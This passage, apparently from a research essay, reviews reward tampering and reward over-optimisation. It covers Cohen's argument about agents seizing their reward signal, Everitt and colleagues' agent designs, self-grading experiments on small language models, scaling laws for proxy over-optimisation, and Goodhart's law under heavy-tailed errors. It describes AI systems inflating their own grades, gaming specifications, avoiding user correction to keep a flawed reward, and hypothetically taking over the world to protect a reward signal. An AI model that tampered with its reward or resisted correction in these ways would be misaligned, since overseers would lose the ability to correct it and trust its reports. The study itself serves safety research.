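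Evolution looks like a counterexample, since it selected people for having descendants and most people don't devote their lives to that. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can select only on what has happened. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved to exploit them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent on imagined cases of this kind and correct it before it met real ones. That may be right about future algorithms, but then the result depends on how developers train the agent as well as how capable it is.

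### What still matters once the task drops out

If the agent does come to maximise the incoming number, the original task no longer guides it. It would secure the camera whether the box reported economic output or one person's satisfaction. But several other details still affect what it does.

The most obvious factor is the agent's time horizon. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour of reward would take over the world. But the agent might stop the clock that ends the hour, so designers should ask how long stopping it would take. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent in a room with its operator, letting it act only by displaying text, and having it count only the reward it receives before the door opens. The agent would then have no reason to pursue a plan that yields reward only after the operator leaves. The drawback is that the outside world benefits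 only from what the operator understands and carries out.

Discounting can matter a great deal or not at all. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a case in which it makes no difference. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action that yields 1 is always available, and honest work yields at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Tampering at every step is worth

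1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

One step of honest work followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is worth at least 1 − r more, so it is better for every discount factor γ from 0 up to 1.

This works because tampering takes no time and gives up no reward. Suppose instead that it takes ten steps without reward and then yields 1 per step forever, while honest work yields 0.5 per step. Tampering is then better only if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.5, which requires a γ above about 0.93, so an agent with a γ of 0.9 would keep working.

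A low ceiling on the reward also makes a risky attempt to take control of it less attractive, as it did for the agents rewarded for reports and bugs. The agent will still take any safe improvement, however small. But Cohen expects that an agent whose reward is almost certain will be wary of things nobody has tried before, such as taking apart its own computer.

Finally, what an agent would guard depends on which physical thing counts as its reward. This might be the number in front of the camera, the signal in the wire behind it, or the contents of a memory cell. A chatbot that treats hearing "perfect, that's great" as success might interfere with its microphone. An agent that infers its goal from recordings of human behaviour might take over the recording machine so that it keeps recording human-like behaviour. Cohen expects all of these to end badly for people, so the agents would differ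 more in their methods than in the harm they cause.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting also tested free and immediate tampering in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models learned three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An external score measured how good each answer was. For the summaries this was ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

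Training ran for 500 rounds on 100 examples under three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from giving the model control of its reward, not from asking it to grade itself.

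When Llama controlled its own reward, it soon gave its summaries grades of about 0.95, while their external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the honest condition. Much of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that was present without any incentive, and control of the reward added roughly 0.37.

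Grade inflation on the film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed high grade more attractive early in training. Accuracy may also explain part of the gap, because a model that gets 80% of its answers right cannot inflate its average grade by more than 0.20.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, even though correct answers earned nothing in this condition. This may be because Mistral could already do the sums and training did little to change that. That explanation is likelier than Africa and Ting's, which is that capable models may treat good work and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. If Mistral's existing ability does explain the result, the quality of a model's work once it controls its reward may depend on what it could do beforehand.

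The experiment confirms that training will lead a model to tamper with its reward if tampering is easy enough. It is weaker evidence about Cohen's agent, because neither model had to form a theory about where its reward came from or defeat anyone who might object. Each model only had to write a higher number, which training reinforced every time. Cutting the link between grade and reward removed the extra inflation. Africa and Ting warn that a model with more awareness of its situation might inflate its grades even then, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

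### Agents with no reason to tamper

The incentive to tamper also depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. This requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions, through the event, to a reward. If no such path exists, the agent doesn't have the goal, however capable it is. If a path does exist, the agent may have the goal but need not, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

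The running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two settings determine the reward for each rock and each diamond, and at the start they wrongly favour rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting by stepping on it. An ordinary reward maximiser makes both settings positive and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

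The remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent judge every future by the reward function it has now. Let Rₜ be the reward function in force at time t, and Sₜ the state of the world at that time. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises

Rₖ₊₁(Sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(Sₖ₊₂) + …,

so it can gain by changing the later functions. An agent of Schmidhuber's kind maximises

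Rₖ(Sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(Sₖ₊₂) + ….

If an agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function changes a setting so that diamonds and rocks both earn reward, the present function still gives no reward for diamonds. Tampering therefore does not raise the total the agent is maximising.

This does not determine how the agent will respond to being corrected. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect its current one, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its current reward function would control all its future actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or seek a change, so it walks past the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds.

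| How the agent is built | What it does about the settings | What it collects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both positive | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user to prevent a correction | Rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Lets the user correct them | Diamonds |
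| Tries to learn what the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

All four agents are optimal by their own standards and act in the same grid, so their differences come from their design. This is strong evidence against the idea that capability alone leads to tampering. The starting reward also matters, because the agent that protects its current reward function keeps any mistake in it.

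Each design has weaknesses. An agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that is indifferent to changes to its reward function may fail to protect its goal from accidents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a similar result from a 2016 paper by Everitt and three colleagues. They found that self-modification is harmless if the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function, but that an agent that overlooks the effects of modifying itself could damage its goal through indifference.

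A more serious problem for Cohen's argument is that a stable reward function does not stop an agent from holding paper in front of a camera. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering. In their example, the agent tapes small pictures of diamonds to its own lens, and an intact reward function counts them as real. They propose basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what it sees, because an agent that put the pictures there itself knows they are not diamonds.

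For this to work, the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. One version of the agent might record 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the first version would then reward the later one for the opposite of what the designers wanted. Someone also has to specify which beliefs describe a good world. That is manageable for diamonds in a grid, but doing it for the whole world brings back the problem that the magic box was meant to remove.

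Designers could instead keep the agent close to human behaviour. A quantiliser imitates a person but chooses only from, say, the best tenth of what that person might do. Cohen thinks this could work if the imitation were exact. In unfamiliar situations, however, a sensible imitator is unsure and gives small probabilities to many strange actions. A quantiliser that selects for one-in-a-trillion results can then choose an action that the imitator gave a one-in-a-million chance, even though no person would ever take it. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) return to this approach and point out that the leading language models of the time relied on a KL penalty to stay near a trusted policy.

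### The health assistant

An agent that leaves its reward alone can still do terrible things to earn it. A reader's comment under *Physics of RL*, an essay about when training produces reward-seeking, gives a useful example. Somebody who wants to be healthier builds a powerful agent and rewards it according to their heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. The reader describes three outcomes:

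- **Tampering.** The agent sets its own reward signal as high as it can, wipes out humanity and builds a fortress around its processors.
- **Gaming the specification.** The agent forces the user to exercise for ever, with drugs to keep them young and tireless, and kills anyone who might rescue them.
- **Intended behaviour.** The agent suggests exercise routines and cheers the user on.

People could call either of the first two reward hacking, but they have different implications for the irrelevance claim. Once the agent controls the signal, it no longer matters that the signal originally measured steps. But an agent that games the specification still needs the user to take steps, so it might keep them on a treadmill endlessly. If the reward depended on sleep alone, the same agent might keep the user sedated instead. Both outcomes are horrifying, but they result from different rewards.

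The reader also distinguishes planning from treating the reward process as something the agent can change. An agent might tamper slightly by accident, get reinforced for it and tamper more, without ever planning to. This is close to what happened in Africa and Ting's training. The essay's author replied that even the assistant that behaves as intended could be a reward-seeker.

If the agent judged futures by its current reward function, it would lose its reason to alter the reward signal. This would not help the user on the treadmill, because the current function already gives full reward for forced steps. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs do not settle how to specify a good reward.

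## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised harder?

Most of the agents discussed so far have been idealised. With real language models, researchers can increase the optimisation pressure in steps and measure how the true reward changes. But paying people to judge enough replies to plot a precise curve is expensive.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons to predict which of two replies the gold model would choose. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

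They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The model itself does not change, and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the model. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, and a simple formula fitted each curve:

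- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to each curve. This β is not the multiplier of the KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain from best-of-n selection peaks at 2.5, when d = 5. Doubling β halves both the peak gain and the value of d at which it occurs.

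| d | Gain with β = 0.1 | Gain with β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 5 | 2.5 (peak) | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | −4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 |

At d = 5 the first policy is at its best, while the second is no better than when it started. The same pressure can therefore do good or harm, depending on the proxy. (The numbers are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion replies per prompt.)

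Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Both coefficients depended on the proxy. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less steeply. Training on more comparisons also improved gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it.

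Ordinary noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never turns down. Errors with heavier tails can behave differently. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons it learned from, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

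One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 replies to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model also scored higher than the sponge. Results from a single prompt are far noisier than the average curve, and the gold model is also an imperfect measure of answer quality.

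### Do more capable models do more damage?

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that a stronger policy finds the proxy's faults sooner. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence from the initial policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

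Two sizes are limited evidence, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier work with a more worrying result. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) gave agents faulty rewards in several reinforcement-learning environments. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, how finely the agents could control their actions, how noisy their observations were, and how long they trained. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply.

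Recent experiments with language models fall somewhere between these results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with a weak AI judge, which checked medical answers against a list of criteria. At every size, the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger judges rejected rose by about 25 percentage points, though the larger models still gave better answers by the panel's standard. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. It found that a reward based only on outcomes still pointed in the wrong direction at 32 billion parameters, whereas an "answer-aware" reward improved results on average at every size.

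### Over-optimisation without a reward model

If the trouble comes from exploiting a reward model, developers might try doing without one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with a known formula for the best policy under a given reward and KL penalty. It solves this formula for the reward, so a reply counts as highly rewarded if the model has become more likely to give it than it was at the start. Training then adjusts the model directly until the replies people preferred have a higher implied reward than the alternatives.

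*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. The experiments used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 judged the quality of the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

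Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so their exact shape remains uncertain. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example that involves no reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. A policy that gives each of the first two replies half the time fits these preferences perfectly. So does a policy that nearly always gives the third, as long as the first two are equally likely. Because both policies fit the data equally well, training harder on the same data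 doesn't help rule out the second.

### Why pressure cannot replace comparisons

How much pressure can a given amount of data support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this with a mathematical model and an experiment. They find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the policy may have from its starting point. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain.

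In the model, each possible reply has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each reply relevant with probability p. The optimiser sees M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which prompt will come up, and then picks a reply. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

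σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit grows with K because a larger divergence budget allows more optimisation. A policy with a budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random replies, since best-of-n has a divergence of roughly log n. When n is large, the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and replacing log n with K gives σ√(2K).

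The M part arises because M comparisons can give information about at most 2M different replies. The data contain no information about any other reply, so its expected reward is the average, however strongly the optimiser favours it. In effect, the optimiser is looking for the best of the relevant replies in the data, and there are on average at most 2pM of these.

If σ and p are both 1, the data limit is about 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. With 600 comparisons, increasing K above about 7 does not raise the limit any further, and doubling the limit to 7.5 would take about a trillion comparisons. Each extra unit of useful KL budget requires nearly three times as much data.

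Aouad and colleagues also show that an optimiser can come within a constant factor of this limit by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) replies. The same growth holds if the comparisons are noisy, though the constant gets worse.

The bound limits how much the true reward can rise, but doesn't imply that it will eventually fall. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof gives every reply its expected true reward given the data, so it scores unfamiliar replies as average. Optimising such a proxy harder eventually stops raising the true reward, but doesn't lower it on average. The true reward falls only if the proxy gives replies high scores that the data don't justify, for example by extending a pattern like "longer is better" to replies unlike any in the data.

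An obvious weakness of the model is that it treats the rewards of different replies as independent. Training a real reward model to give one rude reply a low score can also lower its scores for other rude replies. Whether the square-root-logarithmic law still holds under this kind of generalisation is an empirical question.

To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 replies to each. Pairing these replies gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they then found the highest gold score that best-of-N selection achieved on 128 new prompts, for any N up to 8,192.

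The predicted curve accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. With added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it still accounted for 95 to 96%. Replacing best-of-N with an idealised version of KL-penalised reinforcement learning made little difference. For the smallest proxy without noise, growth in proportion to M accounted for only 57% of the variation, and growth with √M accounted for 80%.

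This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy labels, and each fit used only ten proxies. The gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined were not normally distributed, which makes the good fit more surprising but does not explain why the formula works.

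Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Using their formula for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, would add βd log k to the final gold score. With β = 0.5, d = 4 and ten rounds, that would be about 4.6. They assumed the coefficients stay the same in every round and did not test this prediction.

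### Similar pressure, different graders

Optimising an imperfect proxy harder does not always produce a peak followed by a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which identifies conditions for four patterns as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the replies that optimisation favours.

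A grader's accuracy on a fixed test can be misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to choose the better of two stories, using a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered immediately led to higher peak performance in seven of eight matched comparisons.

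With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the writing model's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. (These are Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons.) With the matching judge that answered immediately, the rating peaked at 961. An off-the-shelf reasoning judge left the writing model at 542, higher than its trained counterpart did. Raychev and colleagues trained the reasoning judges and the immediate-answer judges with different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Even so, the judge with the higher measured accuracy was often the worse one to optimise.

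The tasks and their scoring criteria also affect how far quality falls. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on medical and science questions, with the same training algorithm and the same AI judge checking answers against lists of criteria. On a separate set of medical questions, a stronger judge's score for the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. This fall was much larger than the medical one, although the two are not strictly comparable because the tests use different questions.

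Yang and colleagues then made a small change to the reward by leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step. This made it harder for the model to gain reward from a trick that satisfied a single criterion. The model's science score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5, and finished at about 53% instead of 46%. Its training score on the full list of criteria was no lower.

### The lawyer who stopped answering

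In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, such as whether a statement counts as hearsay, and to end with a line giving its answer. The proxy rewarded citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, and contained no information about whether the answer was correct. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

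Over training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, even though the model's behaviour changed greatly. At the start, the model answered 90% of the questions and got slightly more than half of those right, so its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. By the end it answered only 11%, so it mostly scored 0. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%. Whether this counts as a decline in the true reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

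The cause may be a length limit. Sahoo and Shenk limited replies to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the proxy still rewarded length beyond that. Replies grew until they reached the limit, and the answer line, which had to come last, may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned habit of avoiding commitment. They also ran the experiment only once, with one random seed.

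Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to their proxy. But the proxy ignores the answer, so a reply of the same length and style with an answer would score just as well. The limit on length put answering at a disadvantage. They suggest asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length. Either change might have prevented much of the collapse without making the proxy any better at recognising a correct answer.

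### How far the experiments are from the limit

The curves support a modest version of the claim that the results are equally bad. Results often get worse under heavy optimisation, and this happens with reward models, AI judges, hand-written formulas and DPO. But when the decline starts and how far it goes vary with the number of comparisons, the size of the grader, where the grader's errors lie, and even the position of the answer line. Within the range researchers have measured, the details of the reward matter a great deal.

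Someone who accepts the irrelevance claim could reply that these differences are temporary. Taken literally, both of Gao's formulas imply that any positive β eventually drives the true reward down without limit, so a better but still imperfect proxy only postpones the fall. But the formulas summarise curves over a limited range, and the largest model trained with IPO showed hardly any decline within its range.

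That range is also small. Best-of-n reached a KL divergence of about 10 in Gao's experiments and 8 in Aouad's. By comparison, a policy that always gives one particular 200-word reply has a divergence of about 220 if the starting model would have chosen each successive word a third of the time. Reinforcement learning can move the policy further than best-of-n can, but it also diverges far more for the same gain in proxy reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

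Even with a larger divergence, these models would not be the capable agents that the irrelevance claim is about. They wrote summaries, stories and answers to questions, and none of them had to work out how its grader operated or plan to take control of it. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that their scaling laws may break down once models can. The abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found make this warning credible, because a smooth curve below such a threshold gives little indication of what happens above it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* addresses highly capable agents with a theorem rather than measurements.

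## When does the shape of the reward's errors decide the outcome?

A simple model treats the proxy reward as X = V + E, where V is the true reward and E is the grader's error. Suppose for now that V and E are independent, so knowing how good a reply is doesn't help predict the error. Strong optimisation picks replies with a high X, which favours both high V and high E. Which of them contributes more depends on how likely each is to take extreme values.

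### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average. A draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws and 20 about once in 10⁸⁸. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but a draw from it exceeds 10 about once in 940 draws and 20 about once in 7,300. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive number a. The t distribution meets this definition and the normal does not.

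The table gives the expected true reward of a reply with a given proxy score. The normal distributions are standard, and the heavy-tailed ones are t distributions with three degrees of freedom.

| Proxy score | Both normal | Only the error heavy-tailed | Only the true reward heavy-tailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 | 9.59 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 | 19.80 |
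| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 | 99.96 |

When the true reward and the error are both normal, a score of 20 most likely comes from 10 of each, because two moderately extreme draws are far more likely than one very extreme draw. If only the error is heavy-tailed, an error of 20 is only about 15 times less likely than an error of 10, whereas a true reward of 10 is e⁵⁰ times less likely than a true reward of 0. A score of 20 therefore almost always comes from a mediocre reply with a huge error. The expected true reward peaks at about 1, for scores around 3, and then falls back towards the average of 0 as scores rise. If only the true reward is heavy-tailed, a very high score comes almost entirely from true reward.

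Harder selection magnifies the effect of the errors' shape, which hardly mattered before. Replies that score 2 are worth 1.0 on average if the grader's errors are normal and 0.83 if they are heavy-tailed. For replies that score 100, the averages are 50 and 0.04. This counts against the version of the irrelevance claim that says all imperfect rewards end equally badly. Selection does make some other details unimportant, such as the many small errors in the middle of the distribution, but those are the errors that developers can most easily measure. With the heavy-tailed grader, only about one reply in a test of a thousand would have an error above 10.

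*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives a rule of thumb for how accurate a grader with heavy-tailed errors must be. It assumes that the true reward has an upper limit and that the errors follow a power law. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is about half. Safely keeping only the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995, and best-of-1,000 sampling, which keeps the top 0.1%, would need an even higher one.

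### What a KL penalty can stop

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can completely fail to limit the effect of a grader's errors if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. In that case, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

Such a policy gets an enormous score very rarely. Suppose the starting policy has a chance of 1/x³ of scoring above x, and a new policy scores above some threshold t with probability 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average score, wherever the threshold is. With t at 1,000, an event that used to happen once in a billion tries now happens 1% of the time, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15. With t at a million, the divergence is about 0.0003. If the starting policy's chance of scoring above x were e^(−x), the divergence would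 be about 10 at both thresholds.

The new policy behaves almost exactly like the old one, so its true reward is almost the same too, provided the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though it means only that optimisation fails to improve the true reward. If the errors are instead independent of the true reward and have tails lighter than exponential, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, unless the true reward has a maximum.

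Training may not find a bad policy even if one exists. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both keep growing. They also point out that bounding the reward removes the problem but can create another. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one once both exceed the limit.

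Kwa and colleagues tested whether real graders' scores have heavy tails, using two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The best scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the chatbot's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). Writing that string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 from the original chatbot and raise the average score by about 0.02.

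This is fair evidence that these two models were light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and the models are small by current standards. The theorem does not apply to some newer graders, such as a unit test that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, because they have no tail. A model can still cheat to pass such a test, though.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

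If reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of the true reward. A policy optimised towards high errors may also pick up features that make its replies worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail under optimisation. Independent noise produces only the first, regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for the measure also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal in the same way, as when an instrument reads too low because the wind exceeds its range. Causal Goodhart comes from intervening.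 For example, enough windmills placed according to a map of wind speeds will change the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals exploits the measure. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* assumes independence to isolate the regressional kind. Its advice to optimise freely if the errors are light-tailed is therefore hard to apply to graders that fail in the other three ways. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which even unbiased, light-tailed errors are not safe. The true reward is standard normal, and the grader scores every reply perfectly except those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre replies that the grader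 has overrated, so the expected true reward cannot exceed 1 in the limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define four possible outcomes.

| Form of Goodhart's law | What happens as selection on the proxy gets harder |
| --- | --- |
| None | The true reward approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with it |
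| Benign | The true reward approaches its maximum, but among the top-scoring options the correlation fades to zero |
| Weak | The true reward stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The true reward falls to its minimum |

In the earlier table, the case with two normal distributions is benign and the case with heavy-tailed error is weak. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the normal case stays benign when the error depends on the true reward, as long as the true reward has the larger variance. If the true reward has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected true reward of options scoring above a high threshold m is about

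m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a and b both 1 and c at 0, this is m/2. a + c is also the covariance between the proxy and the true reward before selection. So in this model, if the proxy and the true reward start out positively correlated, selecting harder on the proxy never lowers the expected true reward.

Heavy-tailed errors can do harm when they depend on the true reward. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the true reward is never negative, and large errors occur almost only where it is close to zero. Selecting for a high proxy therefore drives the true reward down to its minimum. This happens faster when the tail is lighter, because large errors are then rarer and occur only in options whose true reward is even closer to zero. At a threshold of 10, the expected true reward is about 1/100 with a tail parameter of 3, and about 1/1,000 with the lighter tail given by a parameter of 4.

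El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but has a slightly heavier tail where the true reward is worse. That difference is enough for hard selection to drive the true reward towards minus infinity. Checking a grader for bias and typical error at every level of quality would not reveal the problem. These examples show what is possible, but nobody knows how closely real graders resemble them.

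### Why almost every proxy can mislead

An agent that acts over many steps chooses among policies instead of single replies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable.

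But suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The worse policy therefore scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same score, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. Such changes also exist among policies that are nearly optimal under the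 proxy, so considering only those policies does not prevent hacking. If the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The definition of hackability is too strict for this to show that every imperfect reward ends badly. A reward counts as hackable even if its only misranking makes a difference of a thousandth of a point, or is one that the optimiser will never encounter. A dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable if the robot could solve climate change while leaving the plates dirty. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

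### Hitting a wall

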